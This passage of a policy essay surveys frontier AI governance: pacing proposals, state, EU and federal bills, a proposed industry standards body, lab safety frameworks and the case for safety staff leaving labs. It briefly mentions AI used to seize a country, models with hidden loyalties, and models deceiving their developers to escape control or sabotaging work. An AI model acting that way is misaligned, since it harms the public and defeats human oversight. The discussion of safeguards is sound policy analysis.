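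Limits on the pace of AI development would give inspectors and engineers more time. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The labs would find it hard to arrange a slowdown among themselves, because an agreement between rivals to hold back products looks very much like a cartel and might break competition law unless a government approved it.

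Public control could mean nationalising a lab, building a public one or giving officials a veto. Each transfers power from executives to whoever runs the government, who may be no more trustworthy. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes how the White House asked staff at the Commerce Department's supposedly independent centre for testing AI models to report to it informally. If the centre could also block models, a president might use it against a company that had criticised him. Judge Lin found that Hegseth had already punished Anthropic for its criticism, using a law much less suited to that purpose.

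*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines a worse abuse, the use of AI to seize a country. Anyone who tries this today needs soldiers and officials to obey. If AI did their work, a head of state or a lab's chief executive could seize power with far fewer people. The paper recommends testing models for hidden loyalties, making sure no single person can use the best models without oversight, and training military AI to refuse illegal orders. That last safeguard is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's practice of excluding suppliers for limiting what their models will do.

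Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020 to share the gains from AI. A lab would promise in advance to give away part of any profit above some fraction of world output. If the threshold were 1%, or about $1.2tn a year, even Alphabet would owe nothing on its present profits. Signing therefore costs a lab little while it remains an ordinary company, but a lab that earned enough to owe money might also be powerful enough to refuse to pay. It could also move profits between companies, as Alphabet legally does when it sets DeepMind's fees.

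### Where the laws and bills stand

Most frontier AI laws so far require labs to disclose information but let them decide which models to release. The table lists measures roughly from the least to the most demanding.

| Law or proposal | What a lab has to do | Power to stop a model | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow its own safety framework; report serious incidents | None before release | In force since January 2026 |
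| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | None before release | Applies from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce major risks, secure the model, report incidents | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model already on sale | Commission can fine labs since August 2026 |
| Hassabis's standards body | Submit models for review up to 30 days before release | Yes, once the tests become compulsory | Not set up as he proposed |
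| FRONTIER Act | Undergo evaluation by independent organisations | Yes, for dangerous models | Before Congress |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before every release of an advanced model | Yes | Before Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Admit government evaluators, meet safety standards, accept limits on pace | Yes | Discussion draft |

California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. It also protects whistleblowers and sets up a public computing cluster for researchers, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The state can fine a lab up to $1m per violation. Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes, based on its third-quarter figures, so the law relies mostly on publicity.

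New York's law would originally have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since passed a law of the same type.

State law defines a catastrophe narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it must come from a "single incident", so a gradual loss of jobs or a slow concentration of power doesn't count. The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) took the same approach, setting the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1bn of damage. However, the state laws also treat a model deceiving its developer to escape control as a reportable incident, which is not a risk that ordinary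 software such as a spreadsheet poses.

The EU AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide revenue, which for Alphabet would be over $12bn. The Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Congress is considering much stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stricter state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the mildest, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system like the one for new drugs, though independent organisations would do the testing. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

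The SAFE AI Act fits best with the view that labs are central. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Regulators could limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow or the resources used to develop them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Like the plan for ordinary firms, the Act would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders.

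Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time. Writing rules faster also carries risks. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an earlier federal draft, warning that nobody had yet developed good measures of loss of control or self-improvement, or trained enough assessors. That draft would also have displaced state laws, possibly before the federal tests worked.

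Anthropic's draft bill shows that a lab can warn of disaster and still resist a veto over its products. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the leaked draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that frontier models be overseen by a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it.

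The body he proposes would choose benchmarks and classify any model that scored above certain thresholds as frontier, whichever country it came from. Labs would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception, working with government laboratories where national security was involved. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Smaller developers would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

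The industry would supply most of the AI standards body's money, which would let it pay for scarce experts and expensive computing power. The body would also depend on the companies it judged, and FINRA's record on this is poor. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites the consultancy SLCG, which examined FINRA's power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, although SLCG found at least 13 firms that seemed to qualify. An AI standards body would depend on even fewer companies, each paying a larger share of its budget.

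Altman and Elon Musk both called the plan thoughtful. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research organisation, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but wanted a clear timetable for making them compulsory. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei preferred a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that could block releases from the day it opened. Kahn notes that neither tests for the American market nor foreign copies of them would stop a government from building a dangerous model for its own army.

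A thirty-day review before release could be useful even if the labs are ordinary technology companies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release might give defenders time to fix flaws that a new model could exploit. If open-weight models trail by about four months, the review would give defenders roughly a quarter more time before everyone can use the same abilities. It would do much less about the feedback loop, because the lab could keep using the model internally during the review.

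Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the watchdog running before the end of the year. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three labs now plan to launch a standards body themselves, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Their body would therefore lack the check that government oversight places on FINRA's members.

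### What a safety framework binds a lab to

Until a stronger law passes, much depends on the labs' own safety frameworks. A framework lists dangerous capabilities and sets out what the lab will do when a model reaches each one. OpenAI's, for instance, requires safeguards before release once a model's ability in an area is "high", and during development once it is "critical". The lab runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether its precautions are good enough.

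A company can also change its own safety rules. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protections. In February 2026 *TIME* reported that Anthropic had dropped the central promise of its safety framework, never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic argued that stopping on its own wouldn't help if less careful competitors carried on. This is a serious argument, but it is strongest in a close race, when a promise to stop would also matter most.

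California's law requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published. If the developer makes a major change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore penalize a lab for breaking its own rules, but not for writing weak ones. The law's effect will depend on enforcement, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to influence other governments too.

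In September 2026 six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards a month later, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

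### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

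Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of its length. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, chips that aren't training the new model can do other work, and no other lab has to wait. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress with many uncertain parts, so the true figure could easily be a week or zero.

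A two-day delay adds almost no safety by itself, but six weeks of security work may add much more if Anthropic uses the time to prevent the theft of its next model. The 14-day rule is short, but it matters because it applies to a model's use inside the company, which reviews before release don't cover. The announcement also shows that a listed company can hold back its product without a government order, at least when its founders can outvote the other shareholders, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic would wait six months while OpenAI overtook it.

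### Whether safety staff should leave

In October 2026, Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. A month earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left soon afterwards and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

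People who want safety staff to leave AI labs argue that their presence makes a reckless project look careful, which helps the lab recruit, sell and avoid regulation. Some safety work also speeds up the race. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method of training AI on human feedback, partly to make AI safer, and it later helped make ChatGPT popular. Staff who leave can speak more freely, and their skills are in demand elsewhere, especially among the auditors that six companies have to hire this month.

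Staff who stay can see unreleased models and change how the company trains them. If they resign, the lab will probably replace them with people who worry less. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% and still works there, though he judges current models low-risk. Staff can also pressure a company together, as OpenAI's employees did with its board in 2023. Those who leave can't always move into government. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its original choice to head the federal testing centre because he had once worked for Anthropic.

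If the labs are ordinary technology companies, few people would see a reason for employees to leave, just as few would ask a carmaker's brake engineers to resign. If the labs are central to a transformation, the arguments for leaving and for staying are both stronger, and the choice depends more on the person's job than on a general principle. Someone who mainly makes models more useful to customers is easy to replace and adds to the race between labs. An employee who tests unreleased models for sabotage, however, has access that no outsider can match, and should probably stay as long as the company acts on the results. A credible threat of several hundred resignations might change a company's plans, though a single resignation rarely does.

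### Choosing before the answer is known

Governments and staff can't wait to find out which answer is right. Suppose a measure brings a benefit B if the labs become central, and a net cost C if they stay ordinary. If the chance that they become central is p, the measure is worth taking when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which means that p has to exceed C / (B + C).

| Benefit if labs are central (B) | Cost if they are ordinary (C) | p must exceed |
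|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 5 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 40% |

Two officials could both put p at 14% and still disagree about placing inspectors inside the labs. (Economists in Karger's survey gave that chance to rapid AI progress, which isn't the same thing as p but will do as an example.) One official thinks inspectors would probably prevent a disaster and cost little, so sets B at 20 and C at 1. The expected benefit is then 2.8 and the expected cost 0.86, so this official supports inspection. The other sets B at 3 and C at 2, which gives an expected benefit of 0.42 and an expected cost of 1.72, and so opposes it. Debating AGI timelines wouldn't show them why they disagree, because they differ only on B and C.

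People who agree about how bad a disaster would be can still choose very different values for B, because they may disagree about how likely a measure is to work. If preventing the disaster is worth 20 but inspectors have only a 15% chance of preventing it, B is 3. Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation would gain a few months at most, which makes B small, and would concentrate power in a few companies and the state, which makes C large. They also suspect that it would make disasters more likely. If they are right, B is negative and no value of p can justify the policy. A shorter forecast for AGI therefore wouldn't change their minds without evidence that controls work.

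Narayanan and Kapoor reject this sort of calculation. Insurers can estimate the probability of a car crash because they have records of millions of crashes, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. They also hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The lack of records is a good reason to distrust a precise p, but it matters less when the threshold is low, since people whose estimates run from 10% to 60% will all support a measure with a threshold of 5%. The objection about freedom is harder to answer with arithmetic, because including the loss of freedom in C requires assigning it a numerical value.

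The calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI transforms the world without the labs being central to the change. Inspectors at Anthropic would then miss the dangerous systems, which would run on open-weight models in thousands of other organisations. Resilience would be worth much more than it is in a world of ordinary software. A government that puts all its effort into controlling three companies is therefore assuming both that the change will be large and that the labs will be central to it.

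### Measures that help either way

Some measures have a C so low that almost any p justifies them. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "no regret" policies and include reporting of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government and early-warning systems. Better defences for hospitals and power grids also qualify. People with very different fears can agree on outside audits. Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extinction risks, both signed a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) demanding that the Senate make audits compulsory and independent. Massachusetts may be the first state to require them. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a requirement for independent tests of the most capable models, but it will lapse unless both chambers agree on it by 5 January, as Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts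 might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*.

These measures have drawbacks that are easy to miss. Every report takes engineers' time, which is hardest on small companies. For that reason, the July version of the FRONTIER Act required annual audits only from developers with at least $50m in revenue and $1bn of spending on AI development over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Auditors whom the labs choose and pay may be lenient, as FINRA seems to be. Publishing details of an incident can also give attackers useful information. And politicians may pass a disclosure law, feel that they have dealt with AI, and lose interest in stronger measures.

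Measuring the research feedback loop seems especially worthwhile because the result would change p. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, that would direct the federal testing centre to track how far AI systems develop their successors by themselves. Congress could also decide now what should happen if the measurements reach particular levels. For example, inspectors might enter a lab once independent measurements showed that its research was going three times as fast as before AI. This would impose little burden if the labs turned out to be ordinary, and nobody would have to write a law during an emergency.

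Such a trigger is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. A regulator using METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration, from 1.3 to 3 times, could not tell whether the company was far below the threshold or already at it. A lab that wanted to avoid inspection could also choose what to show. The regulator would therefore need its own access to the labs' records well before the trigger was reached, which is more than a government usually asks of a software company.
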